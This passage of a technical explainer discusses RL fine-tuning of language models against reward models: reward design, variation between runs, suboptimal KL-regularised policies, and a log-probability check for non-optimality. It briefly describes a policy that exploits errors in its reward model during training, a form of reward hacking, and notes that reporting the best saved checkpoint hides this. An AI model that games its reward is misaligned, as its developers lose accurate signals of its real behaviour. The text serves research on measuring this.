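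When one constraint was much easier for the starting model than the other, the policy trained with partial credit learned only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Using the same random seed didn't remove this variation, because calculations on these processors aren't exactly repeatable. An experimenter who ran each reward only once could have concluded that either one was better, depending on the run.

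The trained policies in the main experiment were probably also far from optimal. Shang and colleagues rescaled the scores in each batch to have a standard deviation of 1 and used β = 0.01. With these settings, if one response scores one standard deviation higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies its relative probability by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A run that samples 78,000 responses is unlikely to find the responses that such a policy would produce most often. A reward model that improved the policy in this experiment could still give some of those responses badly wrong scores.

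Malik and colleagues report results for the best saved version of a policy, which has a similar effect. If the policy improves at first and then gets worse as it exploits errors in the reward model, the reported figure comes from before the decline. This is sensible for developers who can also stop training at the best point, but it hides the effect of further optimisation.

The formula for the optimum does offer a way to catch some failures. Under the best policy, the quantity

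r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

is the same for every response to a prompt. In the example with three responses and β = 0.5, it is 0.96 each time. Suppose training stops at probabilities of 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01. The three values are then 0.97, 0.44 and 3, so the policy gives the excellent response too little probability.

An experimenter can compute the probability a language model assigns to any response, and so can calculate these values without knowing Z or training another policy. Large differences between the values prove that the policy isn't optimal for the reward model. The policy may still be suboptimal if the values are equal on a sample, because the sample may not include the rare responses where the reward is highest.
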